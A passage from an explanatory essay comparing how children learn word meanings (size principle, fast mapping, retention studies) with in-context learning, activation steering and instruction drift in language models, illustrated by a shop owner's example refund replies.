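Xu and Tenenbaum tested the theory on 22 students, who helped Mr Frog, a puppet who spoke a different language, find the objects he wanted. The students saw one or three photographs with a new name ("Here are three feps") and picked out the other feps from 24 more photographs. In the Dalmatian trials, those 24 included two other Dalmatians, two dogs of other breeds and four other animals, along with vegetables and vehicles. The vegetable and vehicle trials worked the same way, with green peppers and yellow trucks in place of Dalmatians.

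They then repeated the experiment with 36 three- and four-year-olds, using real toys. The results went in the same direction but were much noisier, perhaps because choosing freely among 24 toys was too hard. The Dalmatians were also unusually popular, possibly because of an animated film. For another 36 children, the experimenters replaced the Dalmatians with terriers, held up ten toys one at a time and asked of each, "Is this a fep?"

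The table gives the results for the adults and this last group of children. The labels "other dogs" and "other animals" stand for the equivalent choices in all three categories.

| Examples | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three of the same breed | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three different breeds | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
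| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

Adults and children both applied a new word much more narrowly after seeing three examples of the same breed than after seeing one, as the size principle predicts. In the children's version, the experimenter named the single toy three times, so children in both conditions heard the word equally often. They applied it more narrowly only when the experimenter used it for three different objects.

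This is hard to explain by elimination, because the second and third terriers rule out no meanings that the first didn't. It's also hard to explain by simple association, because every terrier is a dog, so "fep" has appeared with dog features exactly as often as with terrier features.

To compare the theory with the data more closely, Xu and Tenenbaum needed a list of possible meanings and their sizes. They had the students rate how similar the objects were, and a computer grouped the most similar objects into nested clusters. They treated each cluster as a possible meaning and used the average dissimilarity within it as a measure of its size. The model correlated at 0.89 with the adults' average choices, and at 0.99 once the researchers multiplied the prior for everyday categories such as "dog" by ten. The children's choices fitted slightly better without this boost (0.91 against 0.89).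 Adults may therefore have learned to generalise from one Dalmatian to all dogs through long experience of how others use words.

The 0.99 slightly overstates the support for the theory. The students rated similarity after the word task and were told to judge by the same aspects that had guided their choices, so the model's categories were not independent of the behaviour it predicted. The model's fit to the children's data is more impressive in this respect, because it relied on ratings by other people.

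The possible meanings of a word for a dog fit inside one another, whereas the features of a business letter overlap. Xu and Tenenbaum extend their reasoning to overlapping features with an experiment by Prasada, Ferenz and Haskell. People who saw one irregular lump of an unfamiliar material preferred to call it "some blicket", as if the word named the material. When they saw several identical lumps, they switched to "a blicket", as if it named the shape. If there are more shapes than materials, three lumps with the same odd shape are a bigger coincidence than three lumps of the same material. By this logic, three replies of exactly two lines would be better evidence of a length rule than three polite replies would be of a politeness rule, because most replies to customers are polite anyway.

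### How the examples were chosen

The size principle assumes that examples are chosen from the things a word covers, which is roughly true when a teacher picks them to illustrate the word. Suppose instead that a child visits a kennel that keeps only Dalmatians, points at three of them, and asks whether each is a fep. She is told yes each time, but the dogs are all Dalmatians because of the kennel, and she would have heard the same answers whether "fep" meant "Dalmatian", "dog" or "animal". Her probabilities for these meanings should stay at 5, 75 and 20 per cent, however many of the kennel's dogs she asks about.

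Xu and Tenenbaum tested this with adults and preschoolers in a related study, using unfamiliar computer-drawn objects. In one condition, the experimenter named three very similar objects. In the other, she named one and offered the child a sticker for correctly pointing to two more feps. Children cautiously pointed to objects that closely resembled the first, and the experimenter said they were right. These children saw nearly the same three examples as the first group but extended the word more broadly, as did the adults. In the Dalmatian calculation, only the example chosen by the experimenter would count towards the size principle, so "Dalmatian" would stay at 39 per cent.

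The shop owner's two replies raise the same issue. If she copied the last two that staff sent, the fact that both gave refunds is some evidence of a generous policy. If she took them from a folder labelled "refunds", they are no evidence of how often the shop gives refunds, though they still show how it words the replies when it does. The prompt would look the same in both cases unless she said where the replies came from.

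### Examples seen one at a time

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) explained the effect differently in *Learning Words*. Xu and Tenenbaum's participants saw all three examples side by side, which makes it easy to compare them and notice fine details they share, such as the dark green patch near the stem of each pepper. Someone who has noticed the patch will reject peppers without one. On this account, the narrowing comes from attention and memory, and it should disappear when people see the examples separately, as they usually do in everyday life.

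They first repeated the original experiment with 19 adults and got the same result. People accepted 48 per cent of the other dogs (and equivalents) after one example and 11 per cent after three. They then showed 20 other adults the three pictures one at a time, for a second each, in a repeating loop. This reversed the effect, and people accepted 31 per cent after one example and 53 per cent after three. In a third experiment, 19 adults saw six examples in succession. Under the size principle, they should have been stricter still, but they accepted 52 per cent, which was not significantly different from the 40 per cent they accepted after one example.

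Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, noticed that the two teams' procedures differed in three other ways. Xu and Tenenbaum's adults did the one-example trials first, whereas Spencer and colleagues' sequential experiments began with the trials that had several examples. The teams also grouped the trials differently and differed in whether they reused made-up words. Lewis and Frank varied all four features in 12 online experiments with 50 people each, and registered the plans for ten in advance.

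They measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A positive value means people were stricter after three examples, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Each cell below covers three experiments.

| Presentation | One-example trials first | Three-example trials first |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 1.10 to 1.27 | −0.04 to 0.02 |
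| One at a time | 1.24 to 1.43 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

Lewis and Frank thus reproduced both teams' results, but found that the difference between them came from the order of the trials. When the one-example trials came first, the effect was just as strong with pictures shown one at a time. There was already a hint of this in two supplementary experiments, where Spencer and colleagues kept the pictures side by side but moved the three-example trials to the start. Spencer and colleagues concluded that the order didn't matter, yet the gap between one example and three shrank from 38 percentage points in their main replication to 8 in one experiment and 4 in the other.

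Lewis and Frank suggest that people who have just seen three green peppers treat the next one as a fourth example, and so are strict about it as well. This explains why the effect vanishes, but two results remain puzzling. First, the order mattered just as much when the lone pepper had a different made-up name from the earlier three, although people normally assume that a different word has a different meaning. Perhaps they paid little attention to the names, since nobody tested them on these. Second, there was a small reversal when the pictures were shown one at a time. Lewis and Frank offer only a "highly speculative" explanation, that this format was harder to follow and made people more cautious.

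Spencer and Samuelson later helped build a computer model of the processes they had in mind. *Learning Words in Space and Time*, by Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, describes the model, which represents objects as patterns of neural activity that interact when they are close together in space, time and appearance. It fitted Spencer and colleagues' three experiments better than a Bayesian model did, even though Jenkins and colleagues let the Bayesian model switch the size principle on or off for each experiment. But the sequential trials in those experiments also had the different order, so a good fit can't separate the effect of timing from that of order.

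The suspicious coincidence effect is robust in adults and persists when they see the examples one at a time. The evidence on children is less clear. Xu and Tenenbaum tested separate groups of children on one and three examples, so trial order can't explain those results, but the children could see all the toys at once. No one in this dispute tested children who saw the examples on different days, when they might have forgotten the first terrier before they saw the third.

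### In-context learning as inference

A language model has all its demonstrations in the prompt at once, so it can't forget the first before it reaches the third. Researchers have nonetheless described in-context learning in much the same terms as Xu and Tenenbaum's theory. The idea goes back to a 2021 paper by Xie and colleagues. On this view, training gives a model a large stock of hidden, or "latent", concepts, such as tasks, topics, styles and personas. The prompt is evidence about which concept is in play, and the model's output is an average over all of them:

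p(*y* | *x*) = Σ p(*y* | *c*) × p(*c* | *x*).

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is a possible continuation, and the sum runs over the concepts *c*. Each concept's prediction counts in proportion to its probability given the prompt. This is the same calculation as the one about the poodle. It doesn't require changing the model's weights, because only the probabilities of the concepts depend on the prompt.

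Such a model can change its behaviour quite suddenly. Suppose the odds are initially 1,000 to 1 against a new pattern, and each demonstration is five times as likely under the new pattern as under the old one. Then each demonstration multiplies the odds in favour by five.

| Demonstrations | Odds for the new pattern | Probability of the new pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 5 to 1,000 | 0.5% |
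| 2 | 25 to 1,000 | 2% |
| 3 | 125 to 1,000 | 11% |
| 4 | 625 to 1,000 | 38% |
| 5 | 3,125 to 1,000 | 76% |
| 6 | 15,625 to 1,000 | 94% |

Each demonstration raises the log odds of the demonstrated behaviour by the same amount. But probability is an S-shaped (sigmoid) function of the log odds, so it barely moves at first, rises steeply in the middle and then levels off. An owner who put two example refunds in the prompt and saw no change in the drafts might conclude that the examples were harmless, then find that with five or six the model was offering refunds to nearly everyone.

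### Measuring the switch

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) measured such a switch in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The model answered yes or no to questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" Demonstrations in the prompt showed how someone with a particular persona would answer. The personas were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believed that life has no meaning. The researchers chose these personas because the model was unlikely to answer like them by default but could learn to within 128 demonstrations.

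Each persona came with 1,000 questions. The answer that matched the persona was "yes" for half of them and "no" for the other half, so the model could not do well by repeating a word from the demonstrations, as the small models in Cacioli's experiments tended to do. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to the matching answer.

They combined this with activation steering, which changes the numbers inside the model while it processes a prompt. To find out what to add, they ran the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and took the difference between its average internal activity on each. Adding a multiple of this difference makes the persona more likely, and subtracting it makes the persona less likely. Bigelow and colleagues proposed that steering changes the prior odds, while demonstrations supply evidence:

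log odds = *am* + *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*).

Here *m* is the strength of the steering, *N* is the number of demonstrations, and *b* reflects the odds before either has any effect. The researchers fitted *a*, *b*, *γ* and *α* to the data. If the two influences are additive, one can replace the other. In the table above, steering that multiplied the prior odds by 25 would have the same effect as two demonstrations.

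Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to results at some steering strengths and used it to predict the results at others. The predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over the five personas. They also used the formula to predict how many demonstrations would make the persona more likely than the default, with a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar for personas that were more natural for the model, such as an interest in science, and for a task in which it had to learn scrambled labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

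In this formula, *α* is between 0 and 1, so each demonstration adds less to the log odds than the one before. The table treats *α* as 0, so every demonstration adds the same amount. If *α* were 0.5, a hundred demonstrations would count as much as ten do in the table, and the new pattern would overtake the old one at the nineteenth demonstration instead of the fifth. Going from 11 to 94 per cent would take 27 more demonstrations instead of three. The switch would still look abrupt on the logarithmic scale that researchers often use to plot such results, but much less abrupt to someone adding examples one by one.

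Bigelow and colleagues took the discount from earlier measurements of how predictions improve with longer prompts. The basic Bayesian calculation counts every independent example in full. A learner might reasonably discount examples that partly repeat one another, much as the children didn't treat one toy named three times as three toys, but the study doesn't show that the model discounts examples for this reason.

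It doesn't test the size principle either, because the formula compares a persona with everything else, and neither alternative is a narrower version of the other. A closer parallel to the Dalmatians would be to give a model demonstrations that fit both a narrow rule and a broad one, such as "refund faulty goods" and "refund any complaint", and see whether it favours the narrow rule more as the number of demonstrations grows. The vision-language models that applied new names too broadly had only one example, so their results can't show whether more examples would have narrowed their use.

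The study has other limits. The researchers fitted the formula to average behaviour, considered only two alternatives at a time, and used small models. In one of them, Phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. In Llama, steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and very strong steering stopped having the predicted effect.

### Probabilities in hidden states

Many processes can produce a smooth curve, so it matters whether anything inside a model corresponds to these probabilities. Two papers from 2026 looked for such a correspondence in hidden states, the long lists of numbers a model computes at each point in a text.

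The first, by some of the same researchers, used stories instead of lists of examples. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave a model a story one sentence at a time and asked after each sentence how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was, on a scale from 0 to 10. In one story, the happiness rating dropped when the hero fell into a hole, and it recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped there. The researchers then mapped the ratings and the model's hidden states in a few dimensions, and found that a story traced a fairly smooth path through each map.

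Distances between the emotions correlated at 0.92 across the maps made from the ratings and the hidden states, although six emotions give only 15 pairs to compare. Six related ratings can be expected to fit on a simple map, but the hidden states contain 4,096 numbers, and the researchers recorded them from the story alone, without mentioning any emotion. A linear formula could predict the ratings from the hidden states, and steering the hidden states towards happiness moved the story's path in that direction. The model therefore represented these qualities while processing the text, before any question about them.

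The persona experiments were also tidier than the stories. Each demonstration of a persona supplies roughly the same kind of evidence, whereas one sentence of a story may change nothing and the next may reverse what the earlier ones suggested. The researchers say this makes it hard to directly model learning from ordinary text. Most prompts probably fall somewhere in between, because a handful of emails is less regular than a list of yes-or-no answers.

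In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) instead trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on artificial data for which they could calculate the correct probabilities. In the simplest case, each training sequence listed the rolls of one biased die from a fixed collection, and the network had to predict the next roll without being told which die it was. An ideal learner's predictions would start at the average of all the dice's probabilities and move towards those of one die as the rolls came in.

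The hidden states did just this. After a number of rolls, a hidden state *h* was approximately

*h* ≈ *μ* + *ν* + *β*₁*θ*₁ + *β*₂*θ*₂ + … + *β*ₖ*θ*ₖ,

where *μ* is an overall average, *ν* depends on the latest roll, and each *θ* is a "task vector", a direction that stands for one die. The weights *β* add up to 1, and they closely matched the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for each die. This is much more direct evidence than a curve fitted to behaviour, because the posterior can be read off from inside the network.

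If the network had trained on enough different dice, it could also predict the rolls of a die from outside the collection, based on how often each face had come up so far. It represented these frequencies in its hidden states, in directions almost at right angles to the task vectors. Brown and colleagues had wondered whether GPT-3 learned tasks from its demonstrations or recognised them from training, and these small networks could do both.

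In another test, the researchers scattered a string of brackets through random symbols. A network has to keep track of all the brackets so far to predict the next one, and the hidden states no longer settled into one stable vector per task. Yan and colleagues did find signs of the simpler pattern in full-sized models. In the persona experiment, the weights inside one pretrained model shifted with the number of demonstrations much as a posterior would.

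A two-line apology with a refund is a familiar kind of text, so a model might handle it mostly by recognition. To follow a house rule that no other shop has, the model would rely more on learning from the examples, and these experiments suggest that this ability varies with how diverse the training was.

### Objections to the Bayesian account

One problem with the theory is that both its priors and the weight it gives to evidence can be adjusted, so it can fit many results after the fact. Xu and Tenenbaum multiplied some priors by ten to fit adults but didn't need to for children, and Bigelow and colleagues discounted later demonstrations. Both adjustments are plausible, but predictions made in advance are better support. For example, the theory predicted that the same three objects in the sticker experiment would lead to different conclusions depending on who chose them, which neither elimination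 nor association predicts.

Another problem is that GPT-4o Mini's ratings of invented names don't match how it uses them. A learner with a single set of probabilities should act on them consistently, so this is some evidence against the idea that one posterior underlies everything a model does. The wording of the captions may explain part of the mismatch.

The order and format of examples are a harder test of the theory. The formula for the Dalmatians multiplies chances together, so their order doesn't affect the result. The formula for the personas includes the number of demonstrations but not their order, layout or wording. If rearranging the same examples changes what a learner does, the simple version of the theory is wrong for that learner. Lewis and Frank swapped the order of their trials and found that it is wrong for people in at least one respect.

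The persona study can't show whether it is also wrong for models, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many prompts, and order effects in opposite directions would largely cancel out. They point out that people, too, can look more rational on average than individually. But an average is of little use to someone who will use one particular prompt.

A more sophisticated Bayesian learner could take the order of the examples into account. If the shop changed its refund policy in March, a reply from April should count for more than one from February. A change in refunds is much harder to defend if it comes from numbering the examples instead of separating them with blank lines. The owner can check for either effect by shuffling the replies or changing their layout, and seeing whether the customer with the lamp still gets the same answer.

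## Choosing a meaning and remembering it

A language model doesn't have to remember the examples in its prompt, because they all remain available while it drafts a reply. A child who hears a new word must work out what it refers to (referent selection) and still know it later (retention). Most early studies of fast mapping tested only referent selection, or tested retention in ways that made remembering easy. Critics have since argued that a child can choose the right referent and still learn almost nothing.

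### Two-year-olds after five minutes

Horst and Samuelson (2008), in *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, tested how well the same children chose a word's meaning and remembered it. On each trial the experimenter showed the child three objects, two with familiar names and one without, and asked for either a familiar object ("get the block") or the new one ("get the roke"). The children picked the right object 73 per cent of the time when asked for a familiar one and 69 per cent when asked for the new one, while guessing would give 33 per cent.

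After a five-minute break, the experimenter showed the children three of the new objects, two that she had asked for by name earlier and one that they had seen without hearing a name for it. When she asked for one of the named objects again, they did no better than chance. *Object and Word Familiarization Differentially Boost Retention in Fast-Mapping* (Kucker and Samuelson, 2010) also gives figures for a shortened version with three trials. Twelve of 20 children chose the new object correctly, and three of those 12 could find it again five minutes later.

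This was a stricter test than most. In Markson and Bloom's study, where children remembered the "koba" for a month, the experimenter named only one object. A child could pick it out later by remembering that it was special, without having linked it to a particular word. When a child has to choose between two named objects, remembering that they were special isn't enough to identify the right one.

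The two-year-olds did remember some names if the experimenter held up the right object after each choice, pointed to it and named it again. Even then, they retained only the first four names of the session. Repeating the name while the object was still on the tray with the others wasn't enough.

In *The right thing at the right time*, Axelsson, Churchley and Horst (2012) tried to find out why holding up the object helped. They gave 48 two-year-olds a similar task, using a tray that could light up from below. After each choice, the experimenter named the right object again and either lit it up, put clear covers over the other two, did both, or just pointed. Children who saw the object light up remembered names five minutes later, with or without the covers, but those who only saw her point did not. A child who finds the roke by elimination has to look at the block and the car to rule them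 out, and so may spend little time looking at the roke, which is needed to remember it.

Kucker and Samuelson helped children in a different way, by letting some of them handle the new objects for a minute or two before the task. Other children heard the new words beforehand, and a third group had no preparation.

| Preparation | Chose the right object | Of those, still right after five minutes |
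|---|---|---|
| Handled the objects, including a favourite used as the target | 13 of 19 | 10 of 13 |
| Handled the objects, with a non-favourite as the target | 14 of 20 | 10 of 14 |
| Heard the words | 18 of 20 | 6 of 18 |
| None | 18 of 20 | 8 of 18 |

The groups are small, but both groups that handled the objects remembered well, while the other two did not remember reliably better than chance. The groups that chose best remembered worst, so a high score for choosing is a poor guide to how much children have learned.

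### Remembering for a week or a month

*Rapid fast-mapping abilities in 2-year-olds* (Spiegel and Halberda, 2011) reports a better result from 72 slightly older children, averaging two and a half years old. Each child saw pictures on two screens while a recorded voice asked her to point at one. Six of the requests used new words, such as "glark", and each trial ended three seconds after the word began. At the end, the experimenter showed all six newly named objects together and asked for one. The children were right 39 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent by chance.

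Since the voice had named all six objects, these children must have remembered something about which word went with which object. But they had to remember it for at most three and a half minutes. Only 8 per cent of those tested on the earliest word got it right, compared with 33 to 58 per cent for the later ones. Spiegel and Halberda found no significant effect of delay, though with only 12 children per word they could easily have missed a real effect. They also found that children who had pointed to the wrong picture, or to neither, were right 28 per cent of the time in the final test, so some children evidently learned from a trial they appeared to fail.

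Older children can remember some kinds of word for longer. In *Young children retain fast mapped object labels*, Holland, Simpson and Riggs (2015) taught 354 three- and four-year-olds the word "koba" as a name for an object, a colour, a shape or a texture. Each child heard it once, in a request such as "Can you give me the koba pen?" The table shows how many of the children who chose correctly at first could do so again later. Guessing would give 33 per cent.

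| Meaning of "koba" | After five minutes | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 71% | 58% |
| Colour | 60% | 37% |
| Shape | 76% | 36% |
| Texture | 49% | 36% |

Every group was above chance five minutes after hearing the word, but a week later only the children who had learned a name for an object still were. From these figures, one would expect the weak result of the original experiment, in which children heard a colour word, "chromium", and were tested at least a week later. The results for shape words are more surprising, since young children rely on shape to extend the names of objects. Using shape to identify what kind of thing an object is doesn't seem to help a child remember a word for the shape itself.

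Vlach and Sandhofer (2012), in *Fast mapping across time*, tried to explain why some studies found excellent memory and others found hardly any. They suspected that the successful experiments had included reminders and other aids. To test this, they repeated Markson and Bloom's game, in which children measure unfamiliar objects with rulers, string and pennies. The experimenter mentioned the name of one object once ("Let's measure the koba"), and a different experimenter asked for it immediately, a week later or a month later. Each of the 54 three-year-olds and 54 adults was tested only once, with 18 from each age group at each delay. Most of the children and nearly all of the adults tested immediately were right, but those tested later did significantly worse in both age groups.

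Another 162 children had one, two or three memory aids. The experimenter told all of them that the toy was special. Some also heard the name six times, and some of these then had to say it themselves. Only the children with all three aids showed no significant forgetting over the month. The aids made no significant difference on the immediate test, so a researcher who ran only that test would have concluded that they didn't matter.

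Vlach and Sandhofer say that memory for words follows the usual forgetting curve, which falls steeply at first and then levels off. Their data clearly show a decline, but three delays with 18 children at each are too few to show much about the curve's exact shape. Holland and colleagues suggest that children forget all kinds of words, but at different rates, and forget names for objects more slowly than other words.

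The results conflict less than they seem to. A two-year-old who works out eight new names in a row forgets most of them within minutes, while a three-year-old who hears one name several times and says it aloud may remember it for a month. Children have both kinds of experience in ordinary life, but nobody knows how often each happens.

### Is there a special route into memory?

Mutual exclusivity helps children choose the right object, so it might also help them remember it. A child who rules out the key because it already has a name can concentrate on the link between the new word and the new object. But the choice might be so easy that she puts little effort into it.

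In *Where's the Advantage?*, Bredemann and Vlach (2021) compared these possibilities in preschoolers and adults. The researchers showed them a new object beside a familiar one and asked, "Which one is the wug?" Then they showed the same new object beside a different familiar one and asked for "the dax". Mutual exclusivity points to the new object the first time but doesn't settle the second choice, because by then both objects have names. The children chose the new object on 79 per cent of the first trials. Five minutes later, neither the children nor the adults remembered the first names better than the second.

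Two further experiments with 115 preschoolers made it less likely that the number of words or the length of the task was hiding a memory advantage for mutual exclusivity. The researchers couldn't tell what participants did instead of using mutual exclusivity on the second trials, so they were comparing it with an unknown mixture of strategies. But if mutual exclusivity substantially improved memory, some advantage should still have appeared.

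In 2011, Sharon and colleagues made a bolder claim. They reported that four adults with amnesia and damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that normally stores new memories, could learn names through fast mapping. The patients saw an unknown animal beside a known one and answered a question that let them infer which was which. They remembered the names as well as healthy people did, both ten minutes and a week later. They did much worse when they simply tried to memorise names. This suggested that fast mapping could form long-term memories without the hippocampus.

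*Little evidence for Fast Mapping (FM) in adults* (Cooper, Greve and Henson, 2018) reviews later attempts to find this effect. A close replication with seven patients found no benefit, and neither did two studies with a modified procedure. The only successful replication in patients it covers came from the original group and involved three people. Healthy adults usually remembered names better when they deliberately memorised them. The original group suggests that fast mapping is easily disrupted when people learn too many names at once, which could explain some of the failures, but the evidence for a special route is weak.

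Adults easily work out what a new word refers to, as the experiments with feps and wugs show, but they don't seem to store the answer in any special way.

### Fast competition and slow association

*Word Learning Emerges From the Interaction of Online Referent Selection and Slow Associative Learning* (McMurray, Horst and Samuelson, 2012) explains how children can be so good at choosing a word's meaning yet so bad at remembering it. Its computer model chooses a meaning in a moment but learns it over many encounters. The model has a layer of units for words, another for objects, and a third between them. The links between layers start out weak, with random strengths.

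Suppose the model has already learned "block" and "car", and receives the word "roke" with a block, a car and an unfamiliar gadget. Activity spreads from the word and all three objects to the middle layer, where the units compete. "Roke" adds no activity to the units that connect the block and the car to their names. The gadget's links are weak, but they lead to units that no familiar word uses, and "roke" can activate these too. This gives the gadget a slight advantage, which competition increases.

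A simple calculation shows how competition can turn a small lead into a firm choice. Suppose two candidates begin with 52 and 48 per cent of the activity, and each round of competition squares both shares and rescales them to total 100 per cent. Over six rounds, the leader's share rises from 52 to 54, 58, 65, 78, 93 and finally 99 per cent.

Learning happens alongside this competition, but much more slowly. The model strengthens links between units that are active together and weakens links from active units to inactive ones. If each encounter closed 1 per cent of the gap between a link's strength and its maximum, a new link would reach 1 per cent of its maximum after one encounter and half after 69. So the model can choose the gadget with near certainty and still have almost nothing stored.

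At the test five minutes later, the model has to choose between three unfamiliar objects. The block and the car are gone, so it can no longer use what it learned about blocks and cars, and the new links are too weak to help much. Mutual exclusivity comes from the same process, without any rule that a thing has only one name. The model would also explain why lighting up the gadget helps, since a longer period of activity without competitors would strengthen the right link.

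Two of the model's three creators had run the original retention experiment, so its fit to those results was expected. Its more impressive result is that the same mechanism reproduces other findings, such as children learning words from many ambiguous scenes and understanding more words than they say. A child who remembers a word for a month after one encounter must have formed a stronger link than this slow process normally would. The memory aids in Vlach and Sandhofer's experiment may help form that stronger link, but the experiment doesn't show that they work this way.

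### Extended mapping

The retention tests measure whether a child can pick out the right object, which is only part of knowing a word. Carey (2010), in *Beyond Fast Mapping*, writes that extended mapping can take months or years. In her account, fast mapping gives the child an entry for the new word and puts it in roughly the right area of meaning. This helps the child keep track of the hundreds of words they are working out at once.

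Carey first noticed this by accident. In a study of the words "more" and "less", she asked three-year-olds to make a container have "tiv" green water in it, which they could do by adding water or letting some out. About six weeks later, the same children played a game of opposites in which she said "up" and they said "down". When she said "tiv", most of them looked blank, but about a quarter answered "more" or "less". Those children had heard the word once, with no explanation, and remembered that it was about quantity.

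Complete meanings take much longer. Only two of the 34 children in the two "chromium" studies had fully linked the word to olive green by the end. Number words show how long a partial meaning can last. A two-year-old who understands "one" will hand over one penny when asked, but will grab a random handful for "two" or "four". She knows these words don't mean "one", but it takes her another six to eight months to learn what "two" means. Carey argues that the child needs this time to develop a concept of exact number that she didn't have before, as well as to collect evidence.

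A child who fails a retention test may therefore still have learned something that makes the next encounter more useful. A study of training over several days supports this. In *Word Learning by Preschool-Age Children*, Gordon, Lowry and colleagues (2022) taught 43 children aged four to six the names of nine things on consecutive days. Quick and slow learners differed mostly in how many names they learned on the first day and how accurately they could say them. After that, they improved at similar rates, and they retained the words similarly well a month later.

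### Context and weights

A language model has something like both of these timescales. While it processes a prompt, its hidden states change with each example, which is how it settles on one interpretation of the shop's two replies. Its weights, like the links in McMurray's model, store what it learned through many small adjustments in training.

The two timescales are connected in children but separate in most language models. Each time McMurray's model chooses an object, it also adjusts its links slightly. A child who had forgotten "tiv" might therefore relearn it faster. A language model's weights stay fixed while it generates a reply, so it could process the shop's two examples in ten thousand separate conversations and still need them in the next one, without learning the convention any faster.

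A model has the exact text of the replies as long as they are in the prompt. This is true even if someone resumes the conversation a month later, because the service supplies the same words again. If someone removes the replies, the model loses everything it learned from them.

This perfect record isn't always an advantage. Vlach and Sandhofer argue that forgetting helps children generalise. When a child meets several blickets at different times, each one reminds her of the features they share, while details that appeared only once fade. In an earlier study by Vlach and colleagues, children were tested three minutes after seeing examples, and those who had seen them 30 seconds apart recognised new ones better than those who had seen them one right after another. A prompt keeps every detail, so a joke that a staff member made once remains as legible as the apology that appears in both replies.

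### Conventions in long conversations

Examples can also lose influence before the conversation ends. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation gets too long, the software may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. If the summary records that the shop gives refunds but not that it writes two-line replies, the model will stop following that style.

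Even text that is still in the context window can have less effect as the conversation grows. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave pairs of chatbots different instructions, let them talk to each other, and checked whether each still followed its own. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers traced part of the drift to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier piece of text affects the next word. The original instructions received a smaller share of attention as the conversation got longer.

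A model's instructions lose influence only as other text accumulates. This is a little like forgetting, except that a child's memory weakens over time even if nothing else happens. Repeating the instructions near the end of the conversation can restore their influence, because the model hasn't lost them.

Two studies from 2025 measured related problems in more capable models. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues' *MultiChallenge* tested, among other things, whether models still followed an instruction from the first message several turns later. The best model passed 41 per cent of the whole test. The researchers had selected conversations that were difficult for current models, so this doesn't mean that models failed most ordinary conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues took tasks that models could do from a single complete request and revealed the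 details over several messages instead. Performance fell by an average of 39 per cent. When the researchers put the same fragments in one message, the models did almost as well as with the original request, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over a conversation. The models tended to guess too early and then stick with their guesses.

All the information was still in the context, so that second problem is not a failure of memory. It would affect an owner who started with one example and explained the exceptions later. Companies have since replaced the models in all three studies, so she can't tell from these figures how well a model from late 2026 would do. She could find out by asking for the lamp reply at the start of a conversation and again after fifty other customers.

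### Notes, files and training

Many products make conventions last by putting them back into the context. ChatGPT can save short notes about a user and add them to later conversations. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, loads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, where a team can record how it names its files or formats its code. The model's weights stay the same, and it follows a convention from an earlier session because the software has supplied that convention again.

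If the shop's assistant saves the two replies in its notebook as "customers get refunds", it turns one possible interpretation into an instruction and loses the examples that could have corrected it. A child gradually forgets a word that nobody uses any more, but if the refund policy changes, the assistant will still read the outdated note in full every morning until someone deletes it.

Training can put a convention into the weights. The owner could pay for fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as several hundred of the shop's replies. The model would then tend to write in the shop's style without any examples in the prompt. Companies that make chatbots also use some customer conversations to train later models, depending on their terms and the customer's settings. This is the closest parallel to extended mapping, because many separate encounters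 gradually change how the learner handles the next one.

But a child's slow learning starts from her own experiences, and she begins to benefit from them straight away. A company collects conversations from many people, selects and edits them, and releases a new model months later. Two replies from one small shop would have hardly any effect on that model, but a habit that appears in millions of conversations could change how it writes for everyone, including people who never wanted the change.

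### Growth exponents

Frank compared children and language models on this slow kind of learning. He reported growth exponents of 10.6 to 13.3 in five datasets on children, and about 1 for small language models.

If a child gets 10 per cent older, the odds that she says a particular word are multiplied by 1.1 raised to the exponent. If a 20-month-old has a 20 per cent chance of saying "spoon", her chance at 22 months would be 22 per cent with an exponent of 1, 41 per cent with 10.6, and 47 per cent with 13.3.

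McMurray argued in 2007 that toddlers' vocabularies could take off even if children learned at a constant rate, because evidence for many words builds up at once and a lot of them become familiar at about the same time. An exponent of 1 represents this simpler account. Frank found that it fitted all five data sets much worse and predicted that children wouldn't say many common early words until adolescence. A slow process that never sped up would therefore take too long, so either the links form faster as children grow, or children get better at extracting information from each encounter.

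To get comparable figures for language models, Frank measured how well they predicted about 600 words from the parents' checklist. He tracked this during training and across 180 models trained on 18 different amounts of text, from half a million to 24 million words. Each time the amount of text doubled, the models' avoidable prediction error fell by about a fifth, whether the amount was small or large, whereas children gained proportionally more as they got older.

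The comparison is imperfect because children's exponents are based on age, and an older child has a better memory, clearer speech and more experience of language. Parents also reported which words their children said, so some of the acceleration may come from learning to talk rather than learning what words mean. Language models don't mature in these ways. Arranging their training text from easy to hard hasn't made them learn more like children, so the order in which children hear language probably doesn't explain the difference.

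None of these measurements tested whether a model could learn a new word from examples in a prompt. A model can improve at a steady rate in training and still learn to use a word from four sentences, as the models with Minnow training did. The exponent of 1 therefore gives the shop owner no reason to add more examples to her prompt. It is more relevant to fine-tuning, where it suggests that a model doesn't automatically need fewer examples for each new convention it learns. However, Frank's models were far smaller than any she would use.

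## When children take an example as a rule

A learner can remember an example perfectly and still not know whether anyone has to follow it. A new employee who reads the shop's two replies and then writes short, friendly emails may be following a norm or just copying what she saw. We can tell which only by seeing whether she objects when a colleague sends a customer a full-page email.

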